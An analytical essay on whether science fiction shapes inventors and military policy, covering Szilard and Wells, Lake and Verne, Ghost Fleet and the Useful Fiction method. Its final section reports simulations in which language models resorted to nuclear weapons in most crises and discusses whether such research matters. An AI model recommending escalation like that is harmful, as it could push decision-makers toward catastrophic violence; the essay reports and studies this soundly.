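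Szilard denied that the novel gave him the idea of a chain reaction. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), a transcript of tape recordings from about 1960, he says that it made a very great impression on him but that he regarded it only as fiction. He credited a mistake by the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had dismissed industrial atomic energy as "moonshine". Szilard read this in the newspapers in September 1933 and pondered it as he walked around London. As he crossed a street, it occurred to him that if an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, those two could split two more atoms, and so on. After ten rounds, one neutron would have become about a thousand.

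Szilard's letters to the General Electric Company, Ltd. (1934), a British firm, show that he knew the novel. One is addressed to the company's head, Sir Hugo Hirst, and dated March 17, 1934, five days after Szilard began filing patent applications. He sent Hirst the book and recommended three paragraphs on the new source of energy, adding that the rest was rather boring. "Of course, all this is moonshine," he wrote, but on industrial uses the writers' forecast might prove more accurate than the scientists'. Szilard was using science fiction to pitch to a possible funder, much as Singer says engineers do at the Pentagon. The pitch didn't work, and in July the company's laboratories turned down an invention he had offered them, a way to make artificial substitutes for radium, as neither new nor practical.

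Szilard also passes the third test, since he had not worked in nuclear physics when he read the book. The fourth is harder, because Wells could not have given him the mechanism. Physicists discovered the neutron only in 1932. Szilard barely had a working mechanism himself. On his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that Szilard's chain-reaction patent describes "definitely not a bomb, and not really a reactor". Much of the patent covers a scheme in which carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth, which would not have worked. Nobody discovered fission, the splitting of uranium that makes a real chain reaction possible, until late 1938.

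Szilard did say he took an idea of the consequences from Wells. He knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells", so he wanted to keep the patent secret and assigned it to the British Admiralty. When he heard about fission in January 1939, his first thought was "H.G. Wells, here we come!", according to a draft of his memoirs, *America 1938 through November 1940*. He then tried to persuade physicists in America and France to keep their neutron experiments from the Germans, but the French published theirs in March, and his colleagues at Columbia University decided to do the same.

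So the evidence supports the narrower claim that Wells helped Szilard see why the chain reaction was dangerous, and that this affected what he did with it. Even this claim has a weak point, because the link to secrecy comes from the tapes. The 1934 letter shows only that Szilard connected the novel with his physics. In a 1957 letter about the patent, he said he had kept it secret because he was convinced that a chain reaction could set off violent explosions, and the part of that letter printed with his memoirs does not mention Wells.

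Szilard may also have owed Wells more than he thought. In 1932 he talked in Berlin with Otto Mandl, who held the German rights to Wells's books and believed that mankind needed to leave the earth to stop fighting wars. Szilard replied that if he came to agree, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people out of the solar system. He said he forgot the conversation and the novel until he read Rutherford's speech. But someone who had never read Wells might have accepted Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine."

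### Simon Lake and Jules Verne

The influence is easier to see in the submarines of the American builder Simon Lake. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, Lake read Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* at 11. He reread it until he knew Captain Nemo's *Nautilus* well enough to imagine improvements, and within a few years he was sketching underwater vessels. At that age, he is unlikely to have been planning to build submarines before he read the novel.

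Lake also took a specific idea from Verne. Nemo's crew leave the *Nautilus* in diving suits and walk on the seabed, and Lake wanted a diving compartment from the start. In *The Submarine in War and Peace*, Lake (1918) describes submarines that roll along the bottom on wheels and have compartments through which divers can leave and return. These features were not what a navy most wanted, and *Lake submarine of 1906*, a history of one of his boats, says that his stubborn attachment to Verne's ideas put him at odds with his American customer. He kept those ideas even when they began to cost him sales, which suggests that they shaped his design and were not just decoration.

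The weakest part of the case for causation is that Lake's testimony came late. Long after both men had become famous, he called Verne "in a sense the director-general of my life" in his autobiography, which EBSCO's *Jules Verne* quotes. An earlier record comes from Verne, who cabled a New York publication in 1898 that a thousand-mile voyage by Lake's *Argonaut* was evidence that everything in his novel would come to pass.

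Verne influenced the kind of submarine Lake built, but he didn't invent the submarine. He credited a real French vessel, the *Plongeur*, for the *Nautilus*, and the *Plongeur*'s plans had been public for eight years when he wrote the novel, as Luck notes in a profile. Lake's own book includes American and French submarines from long before his time, and it records that his *Argonaut* and his rival John Holland's *Plunger* were both launched in August 1897. Without Verne, the US Navy would probably still have had submarines, though perhaps fewer with a door for divers.

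### The mobile phone and Charlene

Singer did not name an engineer in his example of the *Star Trek* communicator. The usual candidate is Martin Cooper, who led the Motorola team that demonstrated a handheld cellular phone in 1973. Cooper has given different accounts of what inspired him. He appeared in a 2005 television documentary that credited the communicator, but in later interviews he named an older fictional device, the two-way wrist radio in the comic strip *Dick Tracy*.

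Either way, the phone does badly on the third test. Motorola had been making portable two-way radios since the Second World War, more than twenty years before *Star Trek* aired. It is also hard to say what Cooper's team would have taken from the show beyond the idea of a portable telephone, which had already appeared in *Dick Tracy*. Cooper's second answer is still consistent with Singer's general point that fiction inspires engineers, but it weakens the communicator story, because Cooper is its main witness and he later named a different source.

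For Charlene, the *Call of Duty* quadcopter, the evidence is Singer's remark to TED. He named no company, product or date, so the example doesn't pass the second test. It is doubtful that it passes the third, because Singer said in the same interview that children were already flying drones. A contractor developing a small quadcopter in 2013 could have got the idea from a toy drone. A proposal or design document that mentioned the game would settle the matter, especially if the design copied a feature from the game that existing drones did not have.

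### Conan Doyle's warning

A story can also be right about a technology and have little effect on it. Conan Doyle's submarine story, "Danger!", was so accurate that Lake called it "almost uncanny". The German blockade that followed nearly crippled Britain's ability to fight, according to Hsu.

The Admiralty had long regarded the submarine as "the weapon of the weaker power", in a phrase Lake quotes. In 1904, one British admiral approved of building submarines mainly because British crews would then learn the boats' weaknesses. Conan Doyle disagreed with the Admiralty, as did Admiral Sir Percy Scott, who wrote to the London *Times* shortly before the war that submarines had driven the battleship from the sea. Lake believed that a German lieutenant, Otto Weddingen, finally shocked the conservatives by sinking three British cruisers within an hour.

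"Danger!" is only modest evidence that warnings in fiction don't work, since the war began in the year it came out and the navy had little time to respond. But it shows that accuracy is a poor measure of influence. Conan Doyle's story resembled later events more closely than Wells's novel, which set its atomic war in 1956, but Szilard, by his own account, acted on the novel.

### What scientists say about their reading

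Famous cases can't show how common such influence is. In a 2009 conference paper, *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers*, Fleischmann and Templeton tried to study it among people who weren't famous by interviewing fourteen scientists and engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center about their lives and careers. Fleischmann and Templeton each went through the transcripts line by line and listed whatever had influenced the person's choice of career, then compared their lists and grouped the results.

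The researchers sorted the influences into ten groups: science fiction, the space program, formal education, informal education, the job market, luck, personal attributes, values, family and friends, and physical surroundings such as the night sky. The interviewees said that science fiction had kept them interested in science, or that it might be many people's first experience of science. The researchers also identified eight ways science fiction influenced technical work. These included ideas for inventions, which is Singer's claim about devices, and shared culture, which is close to Stephenson's hieroglyphs.

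Fleischmann and Templeton acknowledge that people may misreport their own past, that childhood influences are often impossible to separate, and that fourteen interviews can't show how likely any of those influences is. They planned a broader survey to test their findings. Their sample came from a space agency, where one would expect to find fans of space stories. Because it included only people who had become scientists or engineers, it can't show whether science fiction readers are more likely than other people to enter those careers. It also provides little evidence about weapons.

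Self-reports are still useful for some purposes, since Szilard and Lake were the best witnesses to what they had read and how they felt about it. Szilard's denial is especially valuable because the popular version made a better story. But memory is unreliable about details. The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein recalled recruiting fellow authors, including L. Sprague de Camp, to study defenses against kamikaze attacks during the Second World War. De Camp told Gray that he had done no such work and had spent his time testing things like hydraulic valves and windshield de-icers.

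Even an engineer with an accurate memory can't know what would have happened without the book. Lake could report that Verne had directed his life, but he could not know whether some other book, or a visit to a shipyard, would have led him to submarines anyway. Researchers could get closer to an answer by recording what young people read before they choose a career, then following both those who read science fiction and those who don't.

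## Does useful fiction inform armed forces or confirm what they believe?

Cole and Singer say that *Ghost Fleet* had more effect on policy than anything else they have written. They think officers learned something from the novel and then acted on it. But the novel may also have done well because it confirmed what officers already thought, or were starting to think.

### What *Ghost Fleet* is supposed to have changed

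Cole and Singer say they briefed the lessons of *Ghost Fleet* to more than 75 military and government organizations, including the White House, the CIA, NATO and the Australian Parliament. Other people describe parts of this attention. The Williams Foundation (2016) mentions Cole's talk at that year's Air Power Conference, and a reporter for SOFREP, in *'Ghost Fleet', a fictional novel that challenges military leaders*, met Singer at a special operations conference that had invited him to speak. Mark Jacobsen, a US Air Force colonel, writes in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* (2023) that numerous commanders asked their subordinates to read the novel. The attention was real, but invitations show curiosity more than agreement, and Singer was already a well-known adviser before 2015 who would have received some of them anyway.

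In one story, an admiral yawned in the "Tank", the secure room where the Joint Chiefs of Staff meet, and told the admiral beside him that *Ghost Fleet* had kept him up late. One of its nightmare scenarios involved his own program, and an endnote showed that it wasn't pure invention. The other admiral promised to look into it, which eventually led to an investigation to fix a vulnerability at the center of the plot.

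Cole and Singer name neither the admirals nor the vulnerability, and they presumably heard the story secondhand. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* mentions three government investigations, but attributes that claim to Cole and Singer. If the story is accurate, it is their best evidence that useful fiction can inform armed forces, because an officer learned something about his own program from a novel. But the endnote pointed to research that was already public, so other people in the Pentagon may have been working on the problem before he read the novel.

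Cole and Singer also write that the Navy named a $3.6 billion unmanned ship program "Ghost Fleet". According to the U.S. Navy, the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office started Ghost Fleet Overlord in 2018 to convert large commercial vessels to sail autonomously. The War Zone's *Pentagon's Ghost Fleet Program Ends* reports that the office later transferred four ships to the Navy and shut the program down. But the $3.6 billion probably refers to a Navy plan for ten unmanned ships, the subject of the 2019 news report that Cole and Singer cite.

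Officials may have taken the name from the novel, but "ghost fleet" was already a name for laid-up reserve ships and is an obvious one for ships with nobody aboard. Even if the name did come from the book, it would reveal little about the ships' design, just as "Phaser" revealed little about the design of the Air Force's weapon.

Singer and Cole made their largest claim in 2025, when they said useful fiction had helped make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments" that would not have won approval otherwise. This is also the hardest claim to check, because they named no investment. An office that uses a story to argue for a purchase already wants the purchase, and it usually also has briefings, studies and allies in Congress. If the claim is true, a story can persuade the people who control a budget, whether or not the purchase is wise.

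In one case, though, influential readers liked the novel but the Navy did not follow it. The most prominent weapon in *Ghost Fleet* is an electromagnetic railgun on the USS *Zumwalt*, which turns the tide of a key battle. The head of the Navy read an early copy and shared it with his fellow admirals, but the Navy still retired its railgun program. Singer and Cole think it did so too early, though the Navy may have had good engineering reasons.

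Jacobsen describes *Ghost Fleet* as a wake-up call on China, pointing out that official US strategy in 2015 still welcomed the rise of a "stable, peaceful, and prosperous China". That supports Singer and Cole's view of themselves as dissenters. But he adds that the novel complemented a significant push in Washington to shift attention to the Pacific. A reviewer in The Diplomat (2015) expected it to win great praise from people who were already warning about China's military rise, and thought it might be "slightly guilty of threat inflation". The novel contradicted official policy but agreed with a faction that was gaining ground, so it could have informed some readers and confirmed the views of others.

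The case that the fictional format matters is somewhat stronger. *#Reviewing Ghost Fleet*, a hostile review in The Strategy Bridge, advises people to skip the "disastrous novel" because nearly every idea in it is already in Singer's nonfiction. If that is right, and the novel had more effect than those books, the story may be the reason. But the books came out earlier, when fewer people in Washington were thinking about a war with China.

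### What Daniel and Musgrave found

Cole and Singer's main scholarly support is Daniel and Musgrave's article *Synthetic Experiences* (2017). Daniel and Musgrave propose that people process a story as if they were witnessing its events, even impossible ones, rather than keeping the facts and discarding the fiction. The resulting synthetic experiences can change beliefs, reinforce existing views or displace knowledge from other sources. The theory therefore predicts that fiction matters, but not whether a particular novel will inform its readers, confirm what they believe or mislead them.

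Daniel and Musgrave's evidence is about Tom Clancy, and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) reprints some of it. Senator Dan Quayle quoted *Red Storm Rising*, Clancy's novel about a conventional war with the Soviet Union, to show that anti-satellite weapons were useful. A congressman who wanted to support American shipping said the same novel probably had more impact than all the charts and graphs his side could pull together. Ronald Reagan read it to prepare for the 1986 Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, and recommended it to Margaret Thatcher as a picture of Soviet intentions. According to research that Daniel and Musgrave cite, the novel helped persuade Reagan that American conventional forces were strong enough without nuclear weapons, which gave him some of his confidence in proposing to eliminate them.

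In a symposium on the article, Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues' *Popular Culture Matters* (2019), the political scientist David Sylvan objected that people may have read Clancy because they already held those beliefs. For example, in 1983, three years before *Red Storm Rising* came out, Reagan called for a missile defense that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. He already wanted to be rid of them, though the novel may have helped him picture how a war without them would go.

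Another contributor, Valerie Hudson, doubted that collecting public admissions of influence was enough, given how many stories each person knows. She noted that psychologists still disagree about whether violent media cause violence, after decades of research. Daniel and Musgrave answered that they had deliberately chosen a hard case, since skeptics would least expect fiction to matter at the highest levels of government. They inferred persuasion from what politicians read and quoted, without testing it. They described their findings as evidence "consistent with" their mechanism and called for experiments.

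They also claimed less for *Ghost Fleet* than Cole and Singer suggest. When a contributor worried that they had praised it, they replied that they had only described its reception and compared it to earlier "next-war" novels such as *The Battle of Dorking*, an 1871 story about a German invasion of England. Cole and Singer quote their remark that the novel "may be more effective at converting readers" than conventional arguments, but the quotation begins with the point that the novel's reception reveals something about assumptions within the military establishment. If officers liked the book because it matched their assumptions, fewer of them needed converting. Cole and Singer also cite the article as evidence that synthetic experiences are at least as powerful as academic sources, but its abstract refers only to a "potentially great influence".

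*Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of research on absorption in stories, presents evidence that absorption plays a role in persuasion and discusses reduced resistance as a possible mechanism. A thriller could therefore plausibly get past an officer's objections, but the same mechanism would also help a badly researched thriller.

An experiment could test whether useful fiction informs officers or confirms what they already believe. Researchers would first ask the officers what they believed, then give some of them a story, some a report based on the same research, and some an equally well-researched story with the opposite message. If each story changed the views of only the officers who already leaned toward its message, the stories would be confirming beliefs. Officers who learned from a story should also be able to say which of its details were true.

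### The critics and the replies

Anders Engberg-Pedersen, a Danish professor who writes about war and literature, objects to merging the two. In *The National Security Novel* (2025), he traces how Singer and Cole developed a new genre through "securitization", which he describes as a gradual merging of literature with policy and military strategy. He had been blunter in a 2022 newspaper article, which a blogger translated in *The war and the future, fictional or not* (2022). He compared Singer and Cole's use of fiction to older literature that had become a form of propaganda by creating "the ultimate enemy image".

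*Redskab i sikkerhedens tjeneste* ("A tool in the service of security"; Engberg-Pedersen, November 2026) describes a workshop that Singer and Cole held in Tampa in the late summer of 2022. Forty soldiers imagined political and military threats and turned them into short stories, and the best went into an anthology for US special operations forces. The article describes the futures in this kind of fiction as strikingly alike.

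The stories are alike partly because of FICINT's rules. Writers who must stick to existing or emerging technology, real countries and the next generation or so will tend to pick the same drones and the same enemy. That is reasonable if those are the main threats, but the similarity weakens Cole and Singer's claim that FICINT can "debunk conventional wisdom". An exercise that begins with threats is also unlikely to produce a story in which the supposed enemy turns out to be harmless.

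Jacobsen found a similar pattern when he compared *Ghost Fleet* with two later novels about a war between the United States and China. All three center on the United States, give cyber weapons almost magical powers and lack a sensible strategic logic for the war. But the war in *2034*, by Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis, becomes nuclear, while *Ghost Fleet* almost ignores that risk. An officer who read both would at least notice the disagreement. In a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Looking Beyond the Ghost Scenario*, an Oxford fellow argues more generally that people making policy often plan for a single future without saying so, and that imagining several helps them see what they have assumed.

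Cole and Singer can point to a good counterexample, "The War That Never Was?", a 2020 story by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, and Michael Morell, who once headed the CIA. In it, China achieves its aims over Taiwan largely without fighting, because the United States has prepared, militarily and politically, for a different kind of conflict. The enemy is the usual one, but the story shows US military readers that their assumptions are wrong.

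Will Slocombe, who studies science fiction and has worked with members of the armed forces, makes a different criticism in *Militaries plunder science fiction for technology ideas* (Slocombe, 2021). He argues that military planners take the gadgets and overlook the stories' ideas about society. He cites the writer Frederik Pohl's view that a good science fiction story should be able to predict the traffic jam, not the automobile. Slocombe's example is a British and German report on "human augmentation", the use of technology to enhance people's bodies and senses. The report mentions science fiction only in passing, although science fiction writers have long associated such enhancements with new inequalities and conflicts.

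This is a fair criticism of the report, but it fits *Burn-In* badly. Cole and Singer write that its future will still have traffic, crime and people sleeping in parks, and they argue that a country with crumbling domestic foundations will lose a competition between great powers. They kept the social commentary, although they justified it partly as a matter of national strength. But they can't control what officers take from the book, and *Ghost Fleet* shows how much that can differ from what Cole and Singer meant.

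In 2025, Singer and Cole complained of two misreadings. A Chinese officer had written that they wanted to justify a military buildup in order to start a war with China. An American military professor had called them techno-optimists who thought technology decides wars. Singer and Cole answered that the war in their novel neither starts nor ends well for the United States, and that they meant to show how misplaced faith in technology leads to disaster.

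The early defeats in *Ghost Fleet* support them, but the ending doesn't. Jacobsen also calls the novel fundamentally about gadgets, with most characters serving to introduce a technology and the final railgun shot implying that the war is effectively over. Brent Ziarnick, an Air Force reservist, gave a qualified yes in his review to whether the book enlightens readers about modern warfare, but he expected them to remember an interesting technology and none of the characters' names. If readers this attentive can miss the intended lesson, a story is a risky way to deliver research, whereas a report can state its conclusion on the first page.

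Singer and Cole also have a commercial interest in these questions. Defense One (2026) identified both as founders of Useful Fiction when it launched their series, and a press list on Useful Fiction's website prints "FICINT" with a trademark sign. Most of the evidence that the method works comes from Singer and Cole, who sell it. That doesn't make the evidence false, and consultants who write ordinary reports for the Pentagon have the same incentive. The greater problem is that a command is unlikely to pay for a story in which its own strategy is a mistake.

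Singer and Cole would presumably reply with their rule that a useful story can't be one where everything goes according to plan and the good guys win. The Solarium Commission wanted a story about disaster, but the disaster came from Congress's failure to act, and the commission was asking Congress to act. Singer and Cole say openly that clients use the stories to "drive organizational change" as well as for analysis, so persuasion is part of the purpose for those clients.

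### Singer on AI and nuclear war

In June 2026, Singer argued in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that films about AI and nuclear weapons, from *The Invisible Boy* (1957) to *The Terminator*, had helped focus researchers and policymakers on an unlikely danger. His main example is a King's College London study in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. He said scores of similar projects had received millions of dollars from funders such as the Department of Defense, the Carnegie Corporation and the AI company Anthropic.

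Singer thinks no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. An enemy could manipulate the system's inputs, and there are no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. A US law calls for keeping a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. His main argument is political. Leaders trust their own judgment too much to let an AI pick a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war.

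Singer also thinks armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They need AI to find and hit moving targets, whereas nuclear targets are large and usually chosen in advance. He cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions, though a military might not publish a request for something so secret.

Singer would rather have researchers and governments work on three ways in which AI makes humans more likely to start a war:

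- **Arms racing.** Leaders think the winner in AI will take everything. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched only 59 percent as many capital ships as Britain, and it still fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. Singer doubts that any leader would now tolerate having 59 percent of a rival's AI capability.
- **Miscalculation.** AI produces convincing fakes and makes errors of its own, and a rival's AI is much harder to measure than its ships. Leaders may also overestimate what their own systems can do, especially early in an arms race.
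- **Shorter decision times.** AI-enabled guidance helps hypersonic glide weapons maneuver around sensors and defenses. Leaders who once had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond could have fewer than ten.

Singer makes a good case that these dangers are more likely than a machine with launch authority, but his claim about fiction is weaker. He shows that the films and the grants share a subject, but Gray's work on the 1980s suggests that such a resemblance doesn't establish influence. Funders could have become interested because of past false alarms or the behavior of the models. Singer also doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to research on arms races or hypersonic weapons.

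Researchers who run these simulations can best reply that their work is relevant even if no machine has launch authority. A simulation can reveal what a model tends to recommend, which matters as soon as a staff officer uses the model to summarize intelligence or draft options. A president could make the final decision from a list that a model helped to write. Singer thinks leaders wouldn't follow an AI's advice against their own judgment, but they may not know which parts of a briefing came from an AI. He also says that leaders under time pressure tend to fixate on the first ideas they hear. If so, a model's tendency to recommend escalation would make his second and third dangers worse, and the simulations are one way to detect that tendency.

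This reply doesn't justify policies that go no further than the launch decision. Requiring a human to decide doesn't give that person more time or better information. Singer's proposal to regulate hypersonic weapons would at least address the lack of time.

Singer's rules for useful fiction would exclude *The Terminator* because of its time travel and robot assassins, but they would allow a careful novel about an AI that starts a nuclear war. Language models exist, armed forces are adopting them, and the novelist could cite the King's College study in an endnote. The main obstacle would be the rule that characters must act as real people would, but the novelist decides how a real president would act, which is what Singer and the people he criticizes disagree about. Singer and Cole used their method in *Ghost Fleet*, and Jacobsen still calls its invasion of Hawaii outlandish.

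The rules cover whether the things in a story could happen, but not how likely the whole story is or whether another danger deserves more attention. Fiction can also draw attention to the dangers Singer considers realistic. He uses the film *A House of Dynamite* (2025), whose characters have 18 minutes to deliberate, to show how little time a president might have. Its missile makes a good film for the same reason a rogue AI does, and an audience would need evidence from outside both stories to know which danger to worry about more.
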